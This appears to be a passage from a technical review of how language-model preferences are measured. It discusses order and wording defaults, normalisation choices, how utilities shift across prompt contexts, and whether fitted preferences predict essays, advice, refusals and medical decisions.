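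Averaging makes the scores comparable but doesn't show how strongly familiarity affects the choice. That requires a coefficient, but Xu and colleagues proved that the utilities can absorb features like the familiarity of a fixed description. Choices between two wordings of the same outcome could supply the coefficient. If the base model's scores predict which wording the assistant prefers, and by how much, the analyst has some grounds for applying the scores to outcomes with only one wording.

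### Choices that go against the default

We can also learn about preferences without measuring the default, by looking at choices that go against it. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, the economists Goldin and Reck (2018) give the example of a company that wants to use its customers' data. 40% of customers allow it if they have to opt in, and 65% if they have to opt out.

The 40% who opt in and the 35% who opt out under the other policy both act against the default. Goldin and Reck assume that the policy doesn't change what people prefer, that customers face one policy or the other at random, and that making an option the default never makes anyone less likely to choose it. They also assume that people who would choose the same way under both policies choose what they prefer. Under these assumptions, 75% of customers choose consistently, and 40/75, or 53%, of these prefer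 to share their data.

The other 25% go along with whichever policy they face, so their preferences can't be inferred from their choices. The proportion of all customers who prefer to share could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 65%. If some people react against defaults, the range widens to between 5% and 100%. To get a single figure, the analyst has to assume something about the people who follow the default, for example that their preferences are distributed like everyone else's. This assumption can easily be false. In data on workplace pensions, Goldin and Reck found that the employees most sensitive to the default were more likely to want to enrol.

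It is false for a language model that follows the Bradley-Terry equation with an order effect. In the earlier example with a utility difference of 1 and an order effect of 2, the model picks i 95.3% of the time when i comes first and 26.9% when it comes second. Treating each sampled answer as a separate customer, the formula for consistent choosers gives

26.9 / (26.9 + 4.7) = 85%

Without the order effect, the model would pick i 73% of the time. The formula overstates the preference because the answers that resist the order effect are those in which random variation strongly favoured one option. As the order effect grows, the estimated log-odds approach twice the true utility difference. Averaging the two orders understates the preference, giving 61%.

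Goldin and Reck suggest learning more about people who follow the default by varying something, such as time pressure, that affects how easily they give in to it but not what they prefer. Reasoning length could serve this purpose for a model only if changing it didn't change the utilities. Goldin and Reck's approach also can't detect a bias that is the same under every default policy, just as comparing the two orders of a pair can't detect a preference for vivid wording that is present in both.

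Response times offer another way to fill the gap. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, assume that people decide faster when they have a stronger preference, and that someone who is truly indifferent takes equally long to accept either default. They tested the method on an experiment about COVID-19 vaccination that also included a version without a default:

| Version or method | Share choosing to remain unvaccinated |
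|---|---|
| Default: no appointment | 34.2% |
| Default: vaccination | 30.3% |
| No default | 33.5% |
| Prediction from response times | 33.8% |
| Prediction from averaging the two defaults | 32.3% |
| Prediction from consistent choosers | 31.5% |

Response times gave the closest prediction, but the evidence is weak. The experiment had about 600 participants across its three versions, so each observed share has a standard error of roughly three percentage points, which is larger than the gap between the best and worst predictions. When Benkert and colleagues resampled the data, response times came closest in 57% of the samples.

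For a language model, the number of reasoning tokens might replace response time. An analyst would first have to show that models reason longer when two options are closer in utility, not just when the descriptions are longer or harder to understand.

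## Do fitted utilities stay the same when the prompt changes?

Suppose a researcher uses three prompts to ask a model to choose between a river's recovery and a tree-planting scheme. One prompt contains only the question. In the others, the model makes the choice while writing a news article or a Reddit post. After correction for the order of the options, the log-odds of choosing the river are 2.0 for the bare question, 0.5 for the news article and −0.5 for the Reddit post, which correspond to probabilities of 88%, 62% and 38%.

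If the utility difference is the same under all three prompts, the changes must come from prompt defaults:

2.0 = utility difference + default for the bare question

0.5 = utility difference + default for the news article

−0.5 = utility difference + default for the Reddit post

Subtracting one equation from another cancels the utility difference and leaves the change in the default. The default is 1.5 lower for the news article than for the bare question, and 2.5 lower for the Reddit post. But the three equations have four unknowns, so they can't determine the utility difference or the defaults themselves.

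### Choosing a normalisation

To get a figure for the utility difference, the analyst has to fix the level of the defaults by convention. The table shows three ways to do so.

| Normalisation | Utility difference | Default, bare question | Default, news article | Default, Reddit post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bare question has no default | 2.0 | 0 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| The defaults average zero | 0.67 | 1.33 | −0.17 | −1.17 |
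| The Reddit post has no default | −0.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0 |

Every row reproduces the three log-odds exactly. Using only a bare question means assuming that the question is free of defaults. Averaging across prompts also depends on the analyst's choices, namely which prompts to include and how much weight to give each one. If 80% of the model's choices occurred in Reddit posts and 10% in each of the other settings, the weighted average would be −0.15, and the model would appear to prefer the trees. That average describes the model's typical choice across this mixture of uses, but it is a utility difference only if the defaults cancel in the same mixture.

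Under a stricter rule, a preference is stable only if it has the same sign under every prompt. By this rule, the model has no stable preference between the river and the trees. The rule doesn't require choosing between normalisations, but it doesn't measure the size of a preference, and each added prompt makes it harder to satisfy.

An analyst who can limit the size of the defaults doesn't need a convention. If no prompt shifts the log-odds by more than 1.5 in either direction, the utility difference must lie between 0.5 and 1.0, so the model prefers the river. If the limit is 3, the difference could be anywhere from −1.0 to 2.5. The three answers rule out any limit below 1.25.

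### Added default, changed utility or changed scale

So far, the prompt has only added a default. It could also change the utilities, or change how strongly the model responds to all of them. A more general equation is

log-odds of i over j under prompt k = sₖ(uᵢ − uⱼ) + (dᵢₖ − dⱼₖ)

where sₖ is the scale under prompt k and dᵢₖ is the default attached to option i under that prompt. Suppose options P, Q and R have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 under one prompt, and the researcher then switches to another.

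| Effect of the new prompt | P over Q | Q over R | P over R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The scale halves | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| P gets a default of −1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| P's utility falls by 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

With enough pairs, a change of scale is easy to recognise because it multiplies all the log-odds by the same positive number. It could turn log-odds of 2.0 into 0.5, but not into −0.5. The ranking of the options and the ratios of their utility differences stay the same.

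The last two rows are identical, so comparisons between P, Q and R can't show whether the prompt added a default or changed a utility. Telling these apart requires an assumption about how defaults behave, such as that they don't depend on the stakes. Suppose an extra thousand trees adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the tree-planting scheme under the bare question. If the Reddit prompt only adds a default in favour of trees, the effect should stay at 0.5. If it rises to 0.8 while the effect of an extra river stays the same, the model's utilities have changed. If both effects grow by the same factor, the scale has changed. As before, a default that grows with the stakes would look like a changed utility.

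A researcher can also check whether the same shift appears among unrelated options. If a prompt makes a model favour the first-listed option for names, numbers and cities alike, a changed default is a more plausible explanation than a change in three sets of values.

The prompt may also change what the model is choosing. A model writing a Reddit post might pick the outcome that would make the better post, or the one it expects the user to argue for. Its answer could then change even though its utilities for the outcomes themselves stay the same.

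### Country rankings in five contexts

Trhlik and colleagues tested changes of this kind on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They added a line before the options to tell the model it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, and a line after the options to tell it to reason within that task. A neutral prompt contained only the question. Models could write up to 768 tokens before choosing. The models made more than 1.2 million choices across two experiments.

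The first experiment revisited an audit in which Kerche, Zook and Graham found that ChatGPT favours the Global North, roughly the world's richer countries. The models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were subjective: better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people and a more interesting culture. The other two, democracy and life expectancy, have objective measures. Each model compared every pair of countries 20 times in each order and each context.

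For every model and trait, the team compared each pair of contexts with a Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test. This test adds up the differences over all 105 pairs of countries and checks whether the total is larger than chance would explain. The team left out the roughly 20% of trials in which the answer changed with the order. Of the 300 tests, 37% were significant, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The rate was 40% for subjective traits and 31% for objective ones. The test may miss some changes because shifts in opposite directions can cancel.

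In a second analysis, the team ranked the countries in each repetition and compared the ranks between contexts, correcting for the number of tests. For 76.7% of country-trait combinations, the rank differed significantly between at least two contexts. The figure was 89.3% for subjective traits and 51.3% for objective ones.

These counts show that context matters, but not how much. For example, six of Claude's ten tests on life expectancy were significant, even though its order-consistent answers were unanimous for 104 of the 105 pairs of countries. The significant results must come from the remaining pair, Saudi Arabia and the United States. Life expectancy is also a matter of fact, so a context can change these answers without changing the model's values.

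The North-South gap shows the size of the context effect more clearly. It is the average rank of the Global South countries minus that of the Global North countries, so a positive number favours the North. On subjective traits, the gap varied between contexts by an average of 1.9 positions per model, compared with 0.4 on objective traits. Relative to their own averages, all five models moved towards the South in the vlog context and towards the North under the neutral prompt. On subjective traits, Mistral, Qwen and Claude leaned towards the South overall.

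The team repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with a paraphrase of each prompt. The table gives its North-South gap on subjective traits.

| Context | Original wording | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.68 | 2.41 |
| News article | 2.61 | 2.75 |
| Reddit post | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| School essay | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Vlog script | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The normalisations give different results here too. Treating the neutral prompt as free of defaults gives a gap of 2.68 in the original wording, and averaging gives 2.08. The preference does count as stable if we require the same sign in every context, because this model favours the North in all five.

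Paraphrasing changed the gap by at most about 0.3, while changing the context changed it by up to 2.0. Most of that range comes from the vlog context, though. The other four contexts differ by less than 0.5, not much more than the effect of a paraphrase.

Other measures show a clearer difference between the effects of paraphrase and context. In the same test of choices, changing the context had a significant effect in 22 of 60 comparisons, compared with 3 of 30 for paraphrasing and 8 of 150 for changing the temperature. A paraphrase moved a country by 0.36 positions on average, and a change of context moved it by 1.03 on subjective traits. The paraphrase and temperature checks covered only this model, with one alternative wording per context.

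Reasoning doesn't explain the effect of context. When Llama 3.3 70B had to answer immediately, 41 of the 60 context tests were significant. The team suggests that reasoning adds noise, which makes differences between contexts harder to detect.

Context also changed how often a model's answers agreed across the two orders. Every model was most consistent under the neutral prompt. Claude picked the same winner in both orders in 92% of trials under that prompt, but in only 72% when writing a Reddit post. A weaker response to the options or a stronger order effect could explain the drop, so context probably does more than add a fixed default to each country.

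### Utilities and exchange rates in five contexts

The second experiment used 50 outcomes based on those in *Utility Engineering*, covering human life, money, animals, AI agency, self-preservation and world events. Each model compared every pair ten times in each order, and the team fitted a separate Thurstone model for each context.

The overall ranking was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. A high correlation is less impressive for a list that runs from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease. If prompt defaults shift the log-odds by 2 or 3, they can't reverse a utility difference of 10 but can easily reverse a difference of 1. When an outcome's rank was compared between two contexts, it changed significantly in 21.9% of comparisons, and 60.8% of outcomes changed rank between at least two contexts.

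World events had the most stable ranks, with significant changes in 7% of comparisons, compared with 24% for human life and 34% for animals. Qwen's rankings of the human-life outcomes had a correlation of 0.42 between the two contexts that differed most. When Claude was writing a school essay, preventing AI self-modification ranked above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. The same was true for two regions in the vlog context and for none in the other three contexts.

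Ranks under the neutral prompt differed from those in the other contexts by an average of 2.7 positions. The same average was 3.0 for Reddit and about 2.3 for news, school and vlog. In the country experiment, the models' reasoning under the neutral prompt was also formal and unusually full of hedges such as "perhaps" and "might". Treating this prompt as free of defaults would therefore put the zero point near one end of the range rather than in the middle.

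Exchange rates changed more than the overall ranking. The team set the utility of "no change" to zero in every context and calculated each exchange rate by dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For each pair of outcomes, they then divided the largest of the five rates by the smallest. The median, averaged over the five models, was 2.47. For human life against a fixed sum of money, the typical shift was 1.89.

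| Model | Significant country tests (of 60) | Outcomes that changed rank | Median shift in exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 44% | 1.69× |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 | 60% | 2.15× |
| Qwen3 30B | 21 | 70% | 2.33× |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 | 60% | 2.49× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 70% | 3.68× |

Part of the shift may come from the normalisation. Dividing two utilities cancels a change of scale, but not a change in how the model treats "no change". Suppose outcomes A and B have utilities of 2 and 0.5, measured from "no change", so A is worth four times as much as B. If another context lowers the utility of "no change" by 2 and affects nothing else, the measured utilities become 4 and 2.5. The ratio falls to 1.6, a 2.5-fold shift, although the model chooses between A and B exactly as before. This could happen in practice, because Mistral strongly disfavoured "no change" when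 writing a Reddit post.

The shift of 2.47 also isn't compared with the shift that noise alone would produce. Sampling error is enough to push the ratio of the largest to the smallest of five estimates above 1, and such ratios become very unstable when the utility in the denominator is close to zero. The paraphrase and temperature checks covered only countries. On the other hand, the method ignores the signs of the utilities, so it misses the change when an outcome goes from good to equally bad.

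Qwen's median shift fell from 2.33 to 1.36 when it had to answer immediately, without reasoning, as the models in *Utility Engineering* did. The exchange rate between money and human life still shifted by 1.79, so it was unstable even without reasoning.

### Regular preferences among names and numbers

Choices about lives and money might be unusual because the prompts bring in different views of what matters. Blumer and colleagues gave the models choices with much less at stake, using about 200 pairs each of first names, invented city names and numbers from 0 to 999.

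For each feature, the table gives the range across models of how often the option with that feature won. Not every figure differs significantly from 50%.

| Feature | Type of option | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Larger | Numbers | 70–79% |
| Prime | Numbers | 60–73% |
| Multiple of 10 | Numbers | 37–52% |
| More popular for babies born in 2020 | First names | 65–75% |
| More popular for babies born in 1960 | First names | 34–42% |
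| More letters with a soft sound | First names | 53–62% |
| More letters with a soft sound | Cities | 57–61% |
| Longer | Cities | 39–43% |

The paper's title refers to these soft sounds. People tend to match the invented word "bouba" with rounded shapes and "kiki" with spiky ones. The models slightly favoured names with more "bouba" letters.

Models usually chose the larger number, even though the numbers didn't represent trees, lives or dollars. This is evidence of the pull towards larger numerals that could distort exchange rates.

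Features often occur together, so a win rate alone doesn't show which of them affects the choice. Multiples of 10 won at most 52% of their comparisons. But when Blumer and colleagues built pairs that differed as little as possible in other ways, being a multiple of 10 was a strong advantage.

All these shares are averages over 50 wordings of the question, and some wordings strengthened or reversed a preference. The variation between wordings was larger than sampling noise could explain in 12 of 14 combinations of model and option type. Wording accounted for between 1% and 20% of the total variance in the answers. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it accounted for 20% when the options were numbers, twice as much as which pair was offered. When the options were first names, wording accounted for 7% and the pair for 42%. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 barely changed the average preferences of the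 three models with an adjustable temperature.

In some cases, the reason for the change is clear. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted names alphabetically and numbers by size when asked which option it "would put first". Other changes are harder to explain. The prompt "Please identify your preferred option" also produced unusual answers, though it seems to mean the same as the original question.

A wording that favoured the first-listed name also tended to favour the first-listed city. This suggests a default, since the names and cities have little in common except their place in the prompt.

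The wording also affected how well the answers fitted a single ranking. Blumer and colleagues measured this by the smallest share of answers that would have to be reversed to remove every contradiction. For numbers, the share was 0.2% when the prompt asked which one to put first, and about a third when it asked which one the model would "personally fancy". The most coherent choices came from a prompt that the model apparently treated as a sorting task, so high coherence under one prompt is weak evidence of a value.

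The answers are more consistent when the wordings are combined. For first names, making the answers consistent usually meant reversing 10% to 28% of them for an individual wording, but 7% for a majority vote over all 50. Some improvement was likely because voting removes much of the sampling noise. But the majority should have been much less consistent if the wordings had produced unrelated rankings, so the wordings evidently share a common component. That component may include item defaults, such as a pull towards familiar names.

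### A stable core or a family of preferences?

Ajayi and colleagues describe two opposing views of language models. One is that a model has stable values that its choices can reveal. The other is that a model is a superposition of many possible characters, with no single identity behind them. In the equations, the first view could mean one set of utilities and a default for each context, while the second could mean a separate set of utilities for each context, with no component shared between them.

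Models ranked nuclear war and mass extinction near the bottom in every context that Trhlik and colleagues tested, which supports the idea of a core of fixed utilities. Fixed utilities combined with moderate prompt defaults would produce this pattern, because the defaults would change choices between similar outcomes but not between very unequal ones.

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a broader case for a stable core of values. They gave 106 models 150,000 survey queries each, across 625 scenarios, and scored the answers on ten values, such as power, tradition and benevolence. Each model's answers varied but clustered around a centre. Eleven of 21 representative models had less spread than the least varied national group in a survey of about 95,000 people. Prompts that described social or economic pressure shifted scores for power, stimulation and hedonism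 most, and barely shifted those for benevolence and universalism.

The resistance of particular values to pressure is better evidence than the clustering. Any set of answers has an average, and a habit of choosing the same points on a rating scale would also produce a tight cluster. Zhang and colleagues measure the effect of pressure from a neutral baseline, so how they divide a model's inherent values from the influence of its prompt depends on that baseline. Their results also differ greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model most sensitive to context in the country and utility experiments, had a spread of 0.453, compared with at most 0.221 for the representative models from other developers.

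Trhlik and colleagues instead describe models' preferences as a family of stances, one for each context. They point out that models learn from sources that express very different values, such as news sites and Reddit, and suggest that each context may activate a different set of judgments. The shifts were systematic, and for countries they often went in the same direction in all five models. Random noise wouldn't produce this pattern, but a default that many models learned from similar text could. The team acknowledges that it can't distinguish a change in preferences from a change in the model's prediction of what the user expects.

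Log-odds from different contexts can't by themselves show whether a model has a core utility plus context-dependent defaults or a separate utility for each context. Any family of utilities can be rewritten as a core and defaults by taking the average as the core and each context's deviations from it as the defaults. Conversely, adding the core to the defaults in each context gives a family of utilities. Both descriptions predict every choice equally well, so the claim that a model has a core is testable only if the defaults are restricted in some way.

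Stability under paraphrase doesn't decide between the two views either. With paraphrases, the equation becomes

log-odds = utility difference + default for the context + effect of the wording

Rewording a prompt within the same context changes only the last term. Suppose three paraphrases of the bare question give log-odds of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and three paraphrases of the Reddit prompt give −0.6, −0.5 and −0.4. A researcher who tests only the bare question will find a stable preference for the river. But a core utility difference of 0.67 plus a default of 1.33 would produce the same result as a utility difference of 2.0 that exists only in that context. The robustness checks in *Utility Engineering*, such as translating the prompt and adding unrelated text before the question, also kept the task the same.

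Limiting the defaults to a few measured features would allow a better test. An analyst could fit one set of utilities to four contexts, with separate coefficients in each for order, wording and the size of any numerals, and then estimate the coefficients for a fifth context from a small sample of its choices. If the shared utilities predicted the remaining close choices in the fifth context about as well as utilities fitted to that context itself, that would be good evidence of a shared core. The data that Trhlik and colleagues have released could support a first attempt.

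A related test changes the form of the question instead of the task. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), models read a person's preferences and then judge flights, apartments and hotels for that person. The paper examines whether one utility function can explain a model's answers about both single items and pairs of offers. Across six models, answers from the same model were persistently inconsistent, especially between the two kinds of question. The preferences belonged to the described person, so a change in the model's own values is an unlikely explanation. If a model had passed, the result would have shown consistency only for the items and prompts tested.

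Choices can also differ even when they share a common core. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found an internal signal that predicted the choices of both a helpful assistant and an evil character, even though the two tended to prefer opposite things.

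## Do fitted utilities predict what a model does elsewhere?

Suppose a model's choices, corrected for order, favour the river's recovery over the tree-planting scheme by 1 in log-odds. A researcher then asks the model to write essays for a competition, half with the river's recovery as the prize and half with the tree-planting scheme. The essay prompt has no first or second option, so a bias towards the first option can't affect the writing. If the model values the river's recovery more, it might write better essays when that is the prize.

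This is a transfer test, which checks whether utilities fitted to one kind of task predict behaviour in another. For the essays, a simple version of the reasoning is

difference in quality = motivating strength × utility difference + side effect of the wording

The motivating strength is how much a valued prize improves the model's work. The side effect is any other effect the prize's description has on the essay. For example, a vivid sentence about a river might lead the model to write more vividly. The numbers below are invented.

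| Case | Utility difference | Motivating strength | Side effect | Difference in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A value that motivates | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A value that doesn't motivate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only a default in the choices | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Only a default, but stirring wording | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A failed transfer doesn't show that the original preference was a default, because the model may be unable to vary its performance or the judges may miss the differences. A successful transfer rules out a default specific to the choice format, such as an order effect, but not an item default, which the outcome's description can also trigger in the new task.

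### A preferred outcome as a prize

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* closely follows this design. It fitted utilities for seven models in four domains. The outcomes in one domain were political policies. In the other three, they were saving some number of people of a given religion, people of a given nationality, or animals of a given species, and the fitted utilities rose almost perfectly with the number saved.

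The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese passages into English. Each prompt said a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text was judged best. The researchers paired texts written for an outcome in the top third of the model's own ranking with texts written for one in the bottom third. Three other models judged each pair in both orders without being told what the sponsor would fund, and the majority verdict counted. The results exclude ties.

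| Comparison | Share won by the first condition | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred prize against dispreferred prize | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to make a maximum effort against none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful prize against no stated prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The effort instruction produced a significant improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the preferred prize produced none. The prize result is weak evidence against small effects, because 54% of the prize comparisons were ties. That left about 138 decisive comparisons per combination, so the preferred side had to win roughly 63% of them for the result to be significant.

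The average over all combinations is more informative. The upper end of its interval, 53.6%, corresponds to log-odds of 0.14, compared with 1.20 for the effort instruction. If preferred prizes motivate these models at all, their average effect is probably at most about an eighth as large as the instruction's.

Several checks make a simple technical failure less likely. Adding an effort instruction to a prompt with a fixed prize, a healthcare programme at a children's hospital, improved the work, so the models weren't already writing as well as they could. Yet preferred prizes did no better than the fixed prize. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help either.

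A larger gap in fitted utility didn't reliably produce a larger effect. Each extra unit multiplied the odds of winning by 1.03 (interval 0.93 to 1.14). In the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps, the preferred prize won by 57.3% to 42.7%. The researchers traced this to the policies and suspect that models wrote worse for policies they ranked very low. The harmful prizes also lowered quality, so perhaps these models do worse work for outcomes they reject without doing better work for outcomes they favour. But the harmful prizes didn't come from the fitted rankings, so the experiment doesn't show whether utilities would have predicted the drop.

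The effort instruction shows that the models can change their writing and that the judges notice, but it tells the models directly what to do, so it doesn't show that a prize could have the same effect. It also made the essays about 17 words longer and the incident reports about 66 words longer, and the judges tended to favour longer texts. A closer check would be to instruct a model to care about giant pandas and then offer the rescue of pandas as the prize. If its writing didn't improve, the design would be a poor test of motivation.

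Tests with objective answers are harder to interpret. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, models solved 57.7% with a preferred prize, 59.5% with a dispreferred prize and 57.3% with none. But a strong effort prompt also didn't raise scores on this benchmark, so the lack of an effect from prizes is weak evidence that preferences don't affect effort.

The researchers conclude that pairwise choices don't reveal desires that motivate behaviour, and the evidence supports this for the prizes and tasks they tested. But it doesn't show that the choices were only defaults. An order effect can't explain why saving more lives nearly always received a higher utility, and a model could judge one outcome better than another without working harder to bring it about. The experiment doesn't settle whether the utility gaps between countries or religions reflect such judgements or item defaults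 attached to the names.

### Advice, refusals and test scores

Other kinds of behaviour do follow measured preferences. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five unnamed frontier models to choose between 72 possible donation recipients, two at a time, and ranked the recipients from the choices in all 2,556 pairs. In separate conversations, they asked the models for advice or offered donations as a reward for correct answers.

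When a user asked which of two recipients to support, the rankings implied by the models' advice correlated with their preference rankings at 0.94 to 0.98. When dividing $100,000 among 36 recipients, the models also tended to give more to those they preferred, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.91. These prompts did not instruct the models to act on their own preferences, although the pairwise prompt described the decision as subjective.

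This is good evidence that the preferences matter to users, who may receive advice shaped by them, but weaker evidence that they are utilities rather than defaults. The pairwise advice repeats the original task with a slightly different question, so an item default towards a familiar name would affect both. Dividing a sum of money changes the format, so an order effect is a less likely explanation, but the names stay the same and an item default could still explain the result.

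All five models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. A preference could cause this, but so could training that makes a model cautious about controversial organisations, if the same caution also lowers those organisations in the ranking.

The results for performance were mixed. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages, and each correct answer would help the user win money for a named recipient. Two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred, and two showed no relationship between preference and accuracy. The fifth tended to be less accurate for recipients it preferred, but this effect was significant on only one of the two sets of questions. Even for the model with the strongest positive relationship, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most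 preferred.

The researchers found no significant effect on harder tasks that required web searches or breaking into practice computer systems. They compared only ten recipients per model on these tasks and warn that they may have missed small effects.

Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may outweigh their preferences whenever a user needs a correct answer. Alternatively, the preferences may be shallow associations from the training data, strong enough to affect how a model ranks names but not how well it performs. Under the first explanation, models with less helpfulness training should show larger differences in performance, whereas the second gives no reason to expect that.

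### Ratings, choices and a model's own answers

Having a model rate responses one at a time is another way to remove the slots. The model can later choose between two of the responses it rated. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) used this design with 5,144 situations, from everyday quarrels to dilemmas about AI policy. It tested 35 configurations, 20 trained to follow instructions and 15 base models.

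Each configuration rated the prepared responses separately, chose between them in both orders, and wrote its own answer. It then chose between that answer and the prepared responses.

Only 17 configurations gave enough usable ratings and choices to compare. In all 17, higher-rated responses were more likely to win, and in the median configuration they won about 73% of the time, counting tied ratings as half a win. Ten configurations met all the study's requirements, including enough valid answers and a consistent direction across the four sources of situations.

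The agreement can't come from an order effect, because the ratings had no order. It could still come from an item default, since an appealing phrase might raise both the rating and the chance of being chosen. There were also many individual exceptions. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to one response but chose another in all eight comparisons. When it wrote freely, it discussed safety and legal options instead.

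Models' preference for their own answers was much stronger. Chetvergov and colleagues scored a comparison +1 if the model chose its own answer in both orders, −1 if it chose the prepared answer in both, and 0 if its choice changed with the order. All 17 configurations that met the test's requirements favoured their own answers. The median score was 0.79, so in the median configuration the model chose its own answer in both orders in at least 79% of comparisons.

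A value could produce this consistency, because a model that cares about honesty might write an honest answer and later choose it. But a model is also likely to write text like its own answer, so an item default could explain the choice as well. The answer may also be more detailed or better suited to the question. Comparing a model's answers with those of other models, matched for length and content, would help to separate these explanations.

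The study also tried to measure the values expressed in each answer. Models often preferred their own answers even when those answers seemed to express different values from the models' earlier choices. This makes shared values a less convincing explanation for the preference, but the measurement was uncertain because different programs often scored the same text differently, and no configuration had enough scorable answers in all four sources.

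The order of the options also significantly changed the choices of all 18 configurations with enough data. Ten leaned towards option A and eight towards option B, with the share choosing A ranging from 39% to 66%. Preferences can therefore carry over to another task even when order clearly affects choices.

### Measuring beliefs before fitting preferences

When outcomes are uncertain, a fitted utility can also reflect the model's beliefs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked for those beliefs separately in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a disease. In another prompt, they asked the model to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision.

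If p is the probability of disease, the expected costs are

diagnosing the disease: (1 − p) × cost of a false positive

ruling it out: p × cost of a false negative

deferring: cost of deferral

The model is more likely to take an action with a lower expected loss, so if it is equally likely to diagnose a disease and to rule it out, the two expected losses must be equal. The loss from a false negative divided by the loss from a false positive is then (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the patient having the disease. If p is 20%, a false negative counts as four times as bad as a false positive. If p is 50%, the two errors count equally. The preferences inferred from the same choice therefore depend on the model's belief, which is why the researchers measured beliefs first. As in Helzner's model, only the ratios of the losses are identifiable, not their overall scale.

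This method still treats one possible default as a preference. The log-odds of deferring over diagnosing the disease are

(1 − p) × cost of a false positive − cost of deferral

A habit of deferring that adds 2 to the log-odds has exactly the same effect as lowering the deferral cost by 2. A model with a true cost of 3 and this habit would appear to have a cost of 1. In some settings the models deferred almost every time, and the fitted deferral cost was close to zero. These models may assign very low utility to errors, or they may give a standard cautious answer to medical questions.

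Yamin and colleagues measured how often a model took the best action given its stated beliefs and a set of costs. They did this both with the costs fitted to its decisions and with the costs it reported when asked.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, true probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 99.2% |
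| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 98.8% |

The fitted costs describe the decisions much better than the models' own reports do. Some of this advantage is automatic, because the researchers chose the costs to match those decisions. A model that nearly always defers is also easy to describe.

A harder test is to change one part of the model and predict the result. If beliefs and preferences are separate, supplying the correct probability should change only the belief. The researchers kept the fitted costs the same and calculated how much each model's decisions should then improve. The predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of −0.26, so the prediction failed.

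When the researchers also refitted the costs to the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75. They conclude that supplying a probability changed the models' effective preferences as well as their beliefs. In particular, deferring appeared more costly. The higher correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the new costs were fitted to the same decisions they were used to predict. The failed prediction is more informative. The number in the prompt may have weakened a habit of deferring, which would appear in the fitted costs as a change in preferences.

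Telling a model which costs to use gave better results. The improvement predicted from the requested costs had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvement. The fitted costs usually moved in the requested direction, but they often undershot or overshot the target.

The estimates barely changed when the researchers added random noise to the stated probabilities or averaged five reports. This shows that random errors in the beliefs matter little, but it doesn't rule out a systematic error, such as a model that always states a higher probability than the one it acts on.

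### Fitting preferences and decision errors together

Another approach is to give the likely defaults and errors their own terms and estimate everything together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) did this for three open-weight models playing games with a scripted partner. In one game, players could pay into a fund that benefited both. In another, they had to contribute enough to avoid a possible loss, and in the third, they drew on a shared resource that could run out. The games lasted one to five rounds.

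The utility in this study depends on the model's own earnings, the partner's earnings, the gap between them and an environmental outcome. Four further mechanisms can make a choice differ from the one with the highest utility:

- The model may repeat or avoid its previous action, whatever that action is worth.
- It may sometimes lapse and pick at random.
- It may look only one round ahead.
- It may give less weight to later rounds.

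Leaving lapses aside, a model with a given planning horizon has

log-odds of repeating an action over switching to another = precision × (value of the repeated action − value of the other) + repetition bias

The repetition bias is a default term in the sense used for pairwise choices, and it is identifiable for much the same reason as a constant order effect. The previous action is better in some rounds and worse in others, so the bias sometimes adds to the value difference and sometimes works against it.

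Including these terms can prevent errors in the estimated preferences. Suppose a model would choose the better of two options 99% of the time but picks at random in 10% of its decisions. It then chooses the better option 94.1% of the time, and the log-odds of that choice fall from 4.6 to 2.8. A fit that doesn't account for the random picks would estimate a weaker response to utility.

Giving later rounds less weight can also be mistaken for selfishness. If giving up one token now brings the partner four tokens in the next round, a model is indifferent when it values the partner's tokens a quarter as much as its own and gives later rounds full weight. It is also indifferent when it values them half as much and gives the next round half weight. Varying the length of the games helps to separate these cases, because the final round has no later rounds to weigh.

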